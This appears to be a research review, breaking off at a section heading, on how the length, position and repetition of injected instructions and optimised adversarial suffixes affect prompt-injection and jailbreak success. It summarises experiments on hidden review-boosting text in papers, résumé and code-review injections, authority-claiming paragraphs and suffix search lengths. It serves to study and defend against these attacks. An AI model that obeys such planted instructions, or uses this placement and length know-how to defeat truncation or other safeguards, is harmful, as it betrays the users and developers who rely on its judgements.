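# How the Length and Position of Adversarial Text Affect Prompt Injection Success

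## Background: injected text, context windows and how success is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The attacker writes an instruction into something the software will read for a user, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and the model follows that instruction instead of the one its user or developer gave. How much text the attacker needs and where it must go matter in practice because an application can restrict both, for example by cutting off any text beyond a set length (truncation).

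### Tokens, windows and the missing boundary

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The token count of a passage varies by model and language, so a 2,000-character limit only roughly matches a 500-token limit, and only in English.

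The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, and the context length is the number it actually reads. Anthropic's *Context windows*, its documentation for developers using Claude, counts nearly everything toward the window: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message so far, tool descriptions and results, and the model's own output. In May 2023, Anthropic's *100k context windows* announced an increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words. Most of the company's current models accept a million tokens, so one planted document can now be many times longer than the entire window of early 2023. If an input is too long, Anthropic's API rejects it, while a chat interface may drop the oldest turns first.

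Applications label the parts of the input with a chat template, which turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens and adds special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the parts. The model processes trusted and untrusted text with the same attention mechanism, the computation by which each token uses information from the others.

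In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solve this by keeping the command apart from the values, so the database engine never executes the values. A language model has no separate channel for data. Training can make it favour text that follows certain markers, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that map instructions and data into one space of numerical vectors, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero successes, but experiments are needed to find out how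 close to zero a system can get and whether the length of the text changes that.

### Injection, direct and indirect, and jailbreaks

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides a model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data segments such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The model should follow the first two and treat the data only as content. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and writes text that overrides the system prompt. In indirect injection, someone outside the conversation plants the text in the data. In David C's example, a recruiter's software scores a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application.

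A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An attack can be an injection, a jailbreak or both. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rules but not the developer's. A harmful request to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there is no instruction to override.

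The same sentence in a document can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on what the user asked for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document that asks its reader to send the completed report to a given address. An agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary.

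Much of the evidence about length comes from jailbreaks, including many-shot attacks, which fill a prompt with dozens to hundreds of examples of the unwanted behaviour. There are good reasons to doubt that this evidence applies to prompt injection. A jailbreaking user can fill almost the whole context window, while someone who edits one web page controls only a fragment of the input. In the vendor rankings that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the channel carrying that fragment has no authority, while a user's message has a medium level. A jailbreak also succeeds when the model writes a certain kind of text, whereas Hofer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when an agent, a model that calls tools such as email or banking step by step, carried out the attacker's chosen action. A length effect found in jailbreak research is therefore only a hypothesis about injection until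 it is tested there.

### Three lengths, three positions, two kinds of repetition

The payload is the adversarial text, and the carrier text is the harmless material around it. (Damianakis and Psounis use "payload" only for the words that state the attacker's request, and call all of the adversarial text the injected text.) A 60-token payload in an 8,000-token document makes up 0.75% of the document. If 500 tokens of instructions come before the document, the payload makes up about 0.71% of the full context.

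Payload length, context length and share are easy to confuse because no experiment can change just one of them. Moving the same 60 tokens into an 80,000-token document cuts the share to 0.075%. Lengthening the payload to 600 tokens brings the share back to 0.75%, but both lengths are then ten times greater than before. So if success falls as carrier text grows, the cause may be the lower share or the greater total. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LongPIBench*, which used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Adding harmless text changed their results, but they could not tell whether dilution or position was responsible.

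Position can mean a place within a document, such as its beginning, middle or end. It can also mean the message role, since the same words may arrive in the user's message or in a tool result, or the time in an agent's run, since a payload may appear in the first tool result or the twentieth. One design choice often changes several of these at once. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early test of indirect injection, put the user's question first, then the web search results, with a planted question at the end. The planted question was therefore last in the carrier text and, apart from a closing tag, last in the user's message.

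An attacker can lengthen injected text by copying one instruction ten times, which adds no new content, or by including ten different demonstrations of a behaviour, each of which gives the model another example of a pattern to continue. Splitting an attack across several documents is different because each document holds only part of the attack.

### Attack success rate and the baseline

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, as judged by a stated test. An ASR means little without the baseline rate, which is the share of clean inputs that produce the same result. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o review code changes that contained an injected instruction to approve them. The simplest attack had an ASR of 27%, but GPT-4o also approved 27% of the changes with no attack present, so the attack did not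 raise the approval rate. The same attack on paper reviews raised the rate of very high scores from 2% to 48%, so it accounted for nearly all of the ASR there.

In experiments on length, the clean input has to be as long as the attacked one. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, so a model may fail at the user's task simply because the document is long. Li and colleagues measured the relative drop in correct answers to the user's question once a planted question was present. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, would be a drop of 25%. Distraction alone could cause that drop, so they also counted how often the output answered the planted question. If it did so in 15% of cases, 60 of every 75 correct answers, or 80%, would still be answers to the user's question.

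A paired design compares the same document with and without an injection. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) takes papers that a model scored below 8 when clean, adds an injection, and counts how many scores rise and how many reach 8. Pairing removes differences between papers but not randomness in the reviewer. If a model's scores vary from run to run, some papers that scored low at first will score higher on a second reading even without an injection, and only a second clean reading would show how many.

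### How many trials are enough

An ASR from a small experiment is a rough estimate. Twelve successes in 20 trials is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. These limits come from Wilson's formula, which for an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 100 trials, the confidence interval extends at most about 10 points either way. Liu and colleagues, who used 100 synthetic documents per task, calculated 9.6. If injected text is tested 20 times at the start of a document and 20 times at the end, the success rates could easily be 45% and 60% even if position has no effect. Zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

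The formula also assumes independent trials. Hofer and colleagues optimised each attack four times and ran each result six times on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. For attacks aimed at a single pair, that makes 1,920 runs but only 80 different situations, so the uncertainty about a new situation is larger than it would be with 1,920 independent trials.

### Judges and attempts

The method used to judge whether an attack worked can change which attack ranks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models on 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. The first was a keyword check that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used a larger language model to rate how specific and convincing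 each answer was. One jailbreak method, which translates requests into languages with little training data, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the keyword check, the best of the eight, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the model judge, the worst. When the researchers looked at 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request.

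The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 1% per try, 90 tries give about a 60% chance. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first compared a method that hides requests in fiction, with one response per request, against a rewriting method with five parallel searches. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for fiction. They then allowed the fiction method five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. Fiction then had a success rate of 66%, against 16% for rewriting. Both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests. But the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, and the change to rewriting altered its search as well as its number of tries.

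Vicuna complied with 24% of the unmodified requests on a single try, so the reduced rewriting attack did worse than sending the requests unchanged. With five tries per unmodified request, the success rate could have been anywhere from 24%, if the same requests always succeed, to about 75%, if every request has the same chance. The fiction method's 66% falls inside that range, so the fiction may have had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack gets.

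Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how an imperfect judge changes the reported ASR. If the true rate is α, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in a different direction on each system. They also cite earlier work in which the reported ASR changed with the length of the model's responses, and consider judge error a plausible cause. If judge error varies with response length, the reported ASR could vary with length even when the true rate does not.

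Agent experiments can avoid part of the problem by checking whether the email was sent or the money moved. Hofer and colleagues compared a model judge with such checks. The judge caught every real success, but on one small model only 52.3% of the successes it reported were real. ASR sometimes measures a different event. In *AttackEval* (2026), it is the share of attack prompts that get past a filter, whatever the model does with them afterwards. A low ASR may also reflect the limits of the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection against agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of only 3.2% because a cost cap cut its runs short.

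## Experiments that move, lengthen or repeat an instruction inside a document

The most direct way to study position is to put the same instruction at different places in the same document and compare the results. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with eight models that answered questions using web search results. They planted another question at the start, middle or end of each search result. The five less robust models, which included Llama 2 70B and several much smaller ones, lost more accuracy on the user's question the later the planted question came. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B were more robust and less sensitive to position, but their accuracy also fell markedly when the planted question came at the end.

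Li and colleagues thought that the weaker models focused on the last part of the prompt and continued the text from there, without working out which question came from the user. In their main tests, they put the planted question at the end because it did the most damage there, so their headline results describe the worst of the three positions. However, the search results were only paragraphs, and all eight models are now old. Experiments with newer models and whole documents give less uniform results.

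### Placement in graded and reviewed papers

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2026) had language models grade 144 papers with and without an instruction to award full marks. Half of the papers came from a collection of student work, and the other half were much longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. The grading scheme had five criteria worth up to two points each, and the researchers anchored the grades near the middle of the scale so that an injection had room to raise them. Each paper had a clean version and six attacked versions. The inserted instruction was either one sentence or a long paragraph, and it appeared at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Each model graded every version ten times, giving 1,440 gradings per model in each condition.

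The main result comes from roughly 40,000 gradings by three frontier models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning either off or set to low. Across these models, the injections raised the average grade by about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed with any version of the injection. GPT-5.2's grades rose slightly in some conditions and depended little on where the injection was placed.

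Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. On the longer research papers, the long paragraph raised the grades it gave by more than 10 percentage points at the beginning and in the middle, but had no effect at the end. By contrast, the grades from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model added for comparison, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and most when the long paragraph came at the end. In the pooled results for the frontier models, the beginning had the largest effect and the end the smallest. That ranking must come largely from Gemini 3 Pro, because placement made so little difference to the others.

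Gemini-3-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, gave a different result. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* hid a one-line instruction in machine-learning papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 when clean. The score rose for 73.4% of the papers with the instruction at the top, 58.2% at both the one-quarter point and the middle, and 91.1% at the bottom. The score reached 8 for 67.1% of the papers with the instruction at the top, 48.1% in the middle and 87.3% at the bottom.

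These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 79 papers, in which scores rose for 72 papers with the instruction at the bottom and 58 with it at the top. Even in a sample this small, chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference. The same papers appear in both conditions, so the comparison depends only on papers whose score rose in one condition and not the other. In the case least favorable to a position effect, scores rose for 21 papers only with the bottom placement and for 7 only with the top. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Random variation in the reviewer's scores could inflate the overall success rate, but it matters less here because it would raise the figures for all four positions.

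Placement affected the written review much less than the scores. The number of criticisms fell for 29.1% of the papers when the instruction was at the top and for 30.4% when it was at the bottom.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers and found only small differences between positions. The model gave a score of 8 to 62.7% of the papers with the instruction on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. The study describes this as a clear U-shape, but the first and last pages differ by only 24 papers. The largest gap, 3.5 points between the first page and the middle, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 7 points if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. A paired comparison might narrow that interval, but the study reports only totals.

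### Code, email and résumés, and the problem of ceilings

Liu and colleagues placed an injection at different positions in four kinds of document, using 100 synthetic documents of each kind. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The injected text was a paragraph written as if by someone with authority over the task, such as a conference organiser or a hiring manager. The table gives the ASR at each position.

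| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53% (first line) | 85% (middle of the code) | 87% (last line) |
| Email summary | 62% (first sentence) | 71% (middle of the attachment) | 70% (last sentence) |
| Paper review | 92% (introduction) | 100% (methodology) | 100% (conclusion) |
| Résumé screening | 100% (education) | 100% (work experience) | 100% (footnote) |

Position had a large effect in code review. The 95% interval for the attack's success rate runs from 43% to 63% at the front and from 77% to 91% in the middle. The rate at the end is only two points higher than in the middle, so the effect comes mainly from the front being a poor place for the attacker. For email, the intervals at the front (52% to 71%) and in the middle (62% to 79%) overlap a good deal, so it is unclear whether position mattered.

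The résumé results illustrate a ceiling effect, since no change of position can improve on an attack that succeeds every time. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be as low as 96%, so position can change this attack's success rate on Llama by only a few points. The same attack might depend heavily on position in a more resistant model. It succeeded for 76% of the résumés on GPT-4o, which would leave room for a difference, but the position test used only Llama.

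A high baseline rate can have the same effect as a strong attack. *Publish to Perish* (2025) examined a real paper that ended with a request for a positive review, printed in white to hide it from human readers. The model rated the paper very highly both with and without the request, so the test could not show whether the request worked. GPT-5-mini has a milder form of this problem. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, it gave an 8 to about half of the papers from one conference without any injection, and it never gave a 10 unless an instruction named that score. This left a fairly narrow range in which position could change the result. The anchored grades of Wanjura and colleagues and the restriction to low-scoring papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* are both ways to avoid the problem.

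At the other extreme, an attack that almost always fails also reveals little about position. The two injected texts had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 wherever they were placed. The model may be insensitive to position, or the texts may have been too weak to work in any position. Distinguishing these explanations would require a stronger attack.

### Whether the end is always the best place

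Several results suggest that an injected instruction works best at the end. The end was the most damaging position in 2023 and again the best one against Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o mini. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four positions in résumés, and their preliminary analysis found the end most effective. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that the end of the text an agent reads is often the better position, and *ToolHazard* (2026) reports higher success in the later fields of a tool's response.

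However, injections do not always work best at the end of a document. The clearest counterexample is Gemini 3 Pro, which reacted strongly to the long paragraph at the beginning and in the middle of research papers but not at all to injections at the end. The result covers 72 long papers, each graded ten times per condition, so a single unusual paper or grading could not have produced it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a test of one defence, that injections in the body of a document worked far better against Kimi-K2.6 than injections at its very start or end. The end had no advantage over the first page against GPT-5-mini, and no clear advantage over the middle in code review.

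The two Gemini models come from the same developer and generation, yet injections at the bottom of the paper were most effective against Gemini-3-Flash and useless against Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments also differed in their task, papers, injection wording and measure of success, so the reversal may not be due to the models themselves. Still, a developer who knows which position is weak for one model on one task has little basis for assuming that the same position is weak for another model or task.

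This limits what an application can gain by discarding the end of long documents. An attacker who knew about the truncation could move the instruction to the top. The Gemini-3-Flash results suggest that this would reduce the share of papers with a raised score from 91.1% to 73.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the share would not fall.

### Why position could matter

One explanation is recency, in that text just before the model's answer may influence the answer more. Another is that the trusted instruction's influence may fade as the model reads further past it. Liu and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that earlier instructions are less likely to override an injection late in a long input.

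The usual experiment cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the trusted instruction comes first, followed by a document containing the payload, and then the answer. Moving the payload 1,000 tokens later in the document puts it 1,000 tokens farther from the trusted instruction and 1,000 tokens closer to the answer. If the document's length is fixed, the two distances always change together, so no analysis of the results can assign the effect to one of them. Using documents of different lengths would let the distances vary independently, but it would also change the amount of harmless text around the payload.

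Li and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations when they moved the user's question instead of the planted one. They put the user's question after the search results instead of before them, so that it was the only text between a question planted at the end of the results and the model's answer. Most of the models then resisted the planted question better, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the exception. If only the planted question's closeness to the answer mattered, the change should have made little difference.

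However, the reversal also made the user's question the last one in the prompt, so the improvement could come from a model's tendency to answer the last question it reads rather than from the injection's distance from the trusted instruction. The new order was not a dependable defence either. When Li and colleagues added an attack phrase suited to it, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-33B still showed large drops in accuracy.

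A better experiment would place the trusted instruction before the document in half of the runs and after it in the other half, and test the payload at both the start and end of the document each time. If closeness to the answer matters most, the payload should succeed more often at the end in both halves. If distance from the trusted instruction matters most, it should succeed more often at the start whenever that instruction comes last. The text around the payload would also have to stay the same. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it changed with position: the "front" of a résumé was the education section and the "end" was a footnote, while the "middle" of an email was inside an attachment. An instruction may look more out of place in some of these settings than in others, regardless of its distance from the answer or the trusted instruction.

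#### Attention

The architecture of language models offers a more detailed explanation. Most use causal masking, so each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this favours early text in a model with many layers. Later tokens draw on intermediate tokens that have already drawn on the earliest ones, so the influence of the earliest tokens builds up from layer to layer. Some methods of encoding position partly offset this bias by weakening attention between distant tokens.

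*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds the effect of residual connections, which carry part of each token's representation unchanged into the next layer. It describes the mixing of information in one layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share that comes from attention. The smaller λ is, the more the last token retains of itself, and the more the balance shifts towards recent text.

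In a small example of how the two forces interact, four tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier tokens. With no residual connection (λ = 1), after two layers 52% of the information in the last position comes from the first token and only 6% from the last. With λ = 0.5, the shares from the first token to the last are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, so the tokens at both ends contribute more than those in the middle.

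The theory therefore allows for very different patterns, including the U-shape in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* and the high success at the top and bottom with Gemini-3-Flash. Because it fits so many patterns, it only weakly explains any particular result. It describes how information mixes, but an injection succeeds only if the model also treats the text as an instruction to follow. None of the document experiments measured attention, so they cannot test the theory.

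One finding by Wanjura and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which models overlook text in the middle. The frontier models mentioned the injection in their grading in 4.1% of trials when it was in the middle, but in only 0.1% when it was at the beginning or end. In at least those trials, the models did not overlook it. An instruction that interrupts an argument halfway through may be more conspicuous than one at either end of a document.

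#### Training

Developers can also create a position effect by accident when they train a model to resist injections. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions injected into its training examples. If the injection always comes last in those examples, the model can learn to ignore the last instruction, whoever wrote it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained with injections only at the end ignored this request, which was the final instruction in its input. A version trained with injections at random positions explained its next step and opened the file.

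A model with this habit would resist injections at the end of a document but remain vulnerable to those at the beginning and in the middle. Gemini 3 Pro behaves this way, but the grading results cannot show whether Google trained it on such examples. If training plays a part, the positions where a model is vulnerable could change with any update, even if its architecture stays the same.

### Repeating the same instruction

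In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, one copy of the instruction raised the score of 58.2% of the papers. Three copies did so for 46.8%, five for 51.9%, seven for 48.0% and nine for 50.6%. With about 79 papers, these differences are too small to show that repetition makes the attack less effective, but there is no sign that it helps.

The figures show that the copies do not succeed independently of one another. If each copy worked independently 58.2% of the time, three copies would succeed in about 93% of cases, twice the rate the study found. When one copy fails in a paper, the others apparently tend to fail for the same reason.

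The results for one copy are identical to those for the first-quarter position, so the researchers probably tested repetition there. The extra copies apparently stayed in the same area too. If they had been spread through the paper, some would have been near the bottom, where a single copy raised 91.1% of the scores. For this model, moving one copy to the bottom had a far larger effect than adding eight copies.

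*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found the same lack of effect with many more papers. GPT-5-mini's average score was 6.86 on clean papers and 7.21 with one instruction. With three, five, seven and nine copies, it was 7.29, 7.27, 7.26 and 7.25. The study suggests that a model either accepts or rejects an instruction, however many times it is repeated. The averages fit that idea, but they would also fit if each copy added a little influence and made the attack a little more conspicuous, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

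Both studies used short, general requests for a positive review, and neither tried repetition on an agent. Repetition might also help an attacker in a way these experiments did not measure. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* points out that extra copies are a safeguard in case the application processes only part of a document. If one copy is at the top and another is at the bottom, one would remain after either end was removed.

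### A sentence against a paragraph

Longer text had more effect in the grading study by Wanjura and colleagues. The paragraph had up to six times the effect of the single sentence on GPT-4o mini and more than twice the effect on the frontier models, although both effects on the frontier models were small. But length did not make up for a bad position. At the end of a research paper, even the paragraph had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

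The paragraph differed from the sentence in content as well as length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The paragraph included a claim of absolute authority over all earlier instructions, a demand for full marks on each criterion and an instruction not to mention the message. The researchers say that length, authority and specificity may all have contributed. They also tested only one sentence and one paragraph, so their thousands of gradings provide a precise comparison of those two texts but little evidence about short and long injections in general. Models mentioned the sentence in 2.3% of trials and the paragraph in 0.6%, but this difference cannot be attributed to length alone either, because only the paragraph contained the instruction not to mention it.

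A second comparison, from Liu and colleagues, also changes length and content together. On GPT-4o, replacing a one-sentence instruction with the paragraph from a supposed authority raised the ASR by 34 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Adding two stock attack phrases to the sentence roughly doubled its length but raised the ASR by only 2 to 8 points. The paragraph was much longer than either version of the sentence, so length may still have contributed, but the small gain from the stock phrases suggests that the paragraph's reasons for complying mattered more.

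A long, authoritative paragraph does not always work either. The one in the grading study had almost no effect on GPT-5.2. The one Liu and colleagues used achieved an average ASR of 61% across four tasks on the later GPT-5.6, against a baseline of 8%. The studies differed in their tasks and measures of success, and also in the kind of authority they used. One paragraph was worded as having general authority over all instructions, and the other as coming from a person who might plausibly have a say in the decision.

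Wording can make a large difference even when all the texts are short. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested five instructions of one or two sentences, placed at the top of the paper. The share of papers with a raised score ranged from 36.7% to 100%. The instruction at 100% asked for a specific top score, and the one at 36.7% asked only for a review without criticisms, so part of the range reflects how closely each request matched the measure. In the earlier study, GPT-5-mini also responded more to a specific request. The model gave a 10 in 30% of cases when the instruction named that score, but never when it asked generally for a positive review.

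Two of the five instructions were identical except that one began with an order to disregard everything earlier. The longer version raised the scores of 73.4% of the papers, and the shorter version raised the scores of 84.8%. With so few papers, the shorter version may not be better, but the extra sentence had no visible benefit.

Measuring the effect of length itself would require a short text and a long one that make the same claims, ideally in many different wordings. The repetition tests come closest so far, and they showed no gain from up to nine times as much text. Extra length therefore seems to help mainly when it gives the attacker room for a more persuasive or more specific request. The attacker does not always need that room, since the instruction at the bottom of the page that raised 91.1% of Gemini-3-Flash's scores was only about ten words long. A length limit that allows research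 papers could not exclude an instruction that short.

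## Experiments on the length of machine-optimised attack strings

A machine-optimised string is a sequence of tokens that an attacker finds with a search program instead of writing by hand. The program chooses tokens that make a particular output more likely, such as an answer that begins with "Sure". Many of these strings look like gibberish, though some methods produce readable text. Most studies place the string after a harmful request and call it a suffix. The search usually needs the model's weights, or at least the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open-weight models, and most of it concerns jailbreaks.

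Wanjura and colleagues compared a sentence with a paragraph that made different claims, so both length and content changed. With a search program, researchers can set the length of the attack string and keep the goal, model and method the same. Even so, four studies from 2024 and 2025 found widely different effects of length on success.

### Conflicting results

The strongest case for long strings comes from *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025), which attacked Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, with readable suffixes of four lengths. The table gives the ASRs, with 95% intervals calculated for the sample of 200 harmful requests.

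| Suffix length | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 13.0% | 9% to 18% |
| 100 tokens | 19.5% | 15% to 26% |
| 200 tokens | 42.0% | 35% to 49% |
| 300 tokens | 65.0% | 58% to 71% |

The increase from 50 to 100 tokens could be chance, but the later increases are too large for that, and the trend shows no sign of levelling off at 300. Extra text alone does not explain the trend, because random readable text in place of the optimised suffixes had an ASR of only 2%, against 42% for the optimised text. The optimised attack had up to 15 rounds per request and stopped at the first success. Even if the random text had only one try, 15 tries would have raised its ASR to no more than 26%.

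Li, Wang and Mao's measure of success is more open to doubt. They counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrase and included keywords from the request. A stricter model judge lowered the ASR at 200 tokens from 42% to 28%, and they did not report its results at the other lengths. Some of their sample responses mix the harmful request with the unrelated subject of the suffix. If longer suffixes cause more of these muddled answers, the keyword check would exaggerate the benefit of length.

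An earlier test on Google's Gemma-7B suggested the opposite. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, allowed 1,000 search steps at each length. The attack worked best at about 25 tokens and had its lowest success rate at 60. They give two reasons why longer suffixes did worse. Searches with longer suffixes tended to reach a lower probability of the desired first word, "Sure", despite having more tokens to adjust. Very long suffixes also led the model to answer an unrelated request, so a response could begin with "Sure" and still be useless to the attacker. The results at 60 tokens support the second reason, because other lengths had a lower average probability of "Sure" but a higher success rate. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a moderate length worked best across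 four open-weight models, although it measured length in invisible characters.

In *DeRAG*, Wang and Yu (2025) attacked the search component that picks documents for a language model to read. They added tokens to a user's query to make this component rank a wrong document highly. The document started at rank 800, and its average gain in rank rose sharply up to four added tokens and flattened after about five.

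That plateau may arise partly because a document at rank 800 can climb at most 799 places. In a separate test with five added tokens, documents that started at rank 100 climbed an average of 76 to 88 places out of a possible 99, depending on the dataset, but reached first place for only 23% to 31% of queries. The average gain can therefore be close to the maximum even when most attacks miss first place, and extra tokens might help more of them reach it.

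Position also affected which queries these attacks succeeded on. Across 100 financial queries, the attack put the wrong document first for 31 with tokens before the query, 31 with tokens after it, and 45 with at least one of the two positions. Some of that gain may come from having two tries, but Wang and Yu concluded that varying the position was more efficient than using only one position.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the shortest strings in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*. On ten open-weight models where their attack succeeded every time, successful additions averaged between 1.3 and 2.6 tokens. But these models were easy targets, since they had complied with 28% to 76% of the same kinds of request with nothing added. On Llama 2-7B, which complied with only 1.5% of unmodified requests, the attack had an ASR of 30%.

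Lian and colleagues also used a classifier to decide when the search had succeeded. It agreed with human judgments about 93% of the time, so a search that tests many candidates could sometimes stop at a string the classifier wrongly counted as a success. Their averages show that a few tokens can be enough when a model is already close to complying, but they don't show that so few would work on a well-defended model.

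### More freedom, harder search

A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible strings of length L, so each added token multiplies the number of strings by V. For Vicuna 13B, where V is 32,000, Lian and colleagues calculate about 1.6 × 10^180 possible strings of 40 tokens. A longer string gives the attacker more options, but a search with a fixed budget can cover a smaller fraction of them.

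The length an attack needs can therefore differ from the length at which a search method works best. Let S*(L) be the highest success rate possible with strings of up to L tokens, and let S(L, B) be the rate that a particular method reaches at length L with search budget B. S(L, B) can fall as L grows, as it did on Gemma-7B, but S*(L) cannot, because an attacker allowed 60 tokens can still use 25. Length experiments measure S(L, B), but a developer choosing a limit on input length needs to know S*(L).

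In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote new search algorithms. One task was to find a 15-token string that made a small model output ten random tokens. Such strings exist, since 15 tokens leave room to ask the model to repeat the ten. Yet the best earlier method, even after automated tuning, only reached a loss of 1.41, where a higher loss means the target output is less likely. Claude's best algorithm reached a loss about ten times lower with the same string length, so the earlier method's poor result came from its search.

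The same gap appears in jailbreaks of Llama 2-7B, the model on which *LARGO* needed 300 tokens to reach an ASR of 65%. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) reached 78% with only 20 tokens and a single final attempt. Their basic search reached 42% at the same length, and most of the improvement came from choosing better among the strings it had already tried. The percentages are not directly comparable with those in *LARGO* because the requests and judges differed. Still, the 20-token result shows that this model does not require long attacks, despite the low success of *LARGO*'s 50-token suffixes.

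The difference between search and need also helps to explain the four conflicting results:

- *LARGO* first optimises continuous numerical vectors and only then turns them into text. Extra tokens probably make this search less difficult than one that swaps individual tokens, which would allow success to keep rising with length.
- The Gemma-7B test spread 1,000 steps over more positions as the suffix grew. The main experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps, and the best length might be greater with that budget.
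- *DeRAG* also fixed the search budget while increasing the length. Its target was a small text encoder that ranks documents, so the attack did not have to overcome a trained refusal.
- The search by Lian and colleagues adds tokens gradually and stops at the first success. Its reported lengths are therefore close to the shortest that this method could find, whereas *LARGO* fixed the length in advance.

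*DeRAG* also shows that an attacker can shorten the attack string by running more search iterations. On scientific claims, a version that always used five tokens took an average of 1,256 iterations. A version that started with one token and added more only when needed averaged 2.3 tokens but took 2,933 iterations. This second version also moved the wrong document into the top ten for 57% of queries, compared with 47% for the first. A tighter length limit may therefore increase an attacker's computing time without preventing the attack.

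The length required also varies between requests to the same model. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a method that can lengthen the suffix after failed attempts, because models refuse some harmful requests more firmly than others. An average best length hides that variation. If a cap on suffix length blocks only the requests that need long suffixes, it lowers the ASR but leaves the model vulnerable to the rest.

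#### What the length leaves out

A suffix is sometimes only a small part of the adversarial text. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed their 25-token suffix inside a long handwritten prompt, and Lian and colleagues put the total at about 480 tokens. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the handwritten part succeeded on every request without an optimised suffix. Twenty-five tokens was therefore the best length for the final addition to a much longer attack. *LARGO* appended its suffix directly to the harmful request, so comparing its 300 tokens with Andriushchenko and colleagues' 25 leaves out most of the text in their attack.

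### Strings that must work on another model

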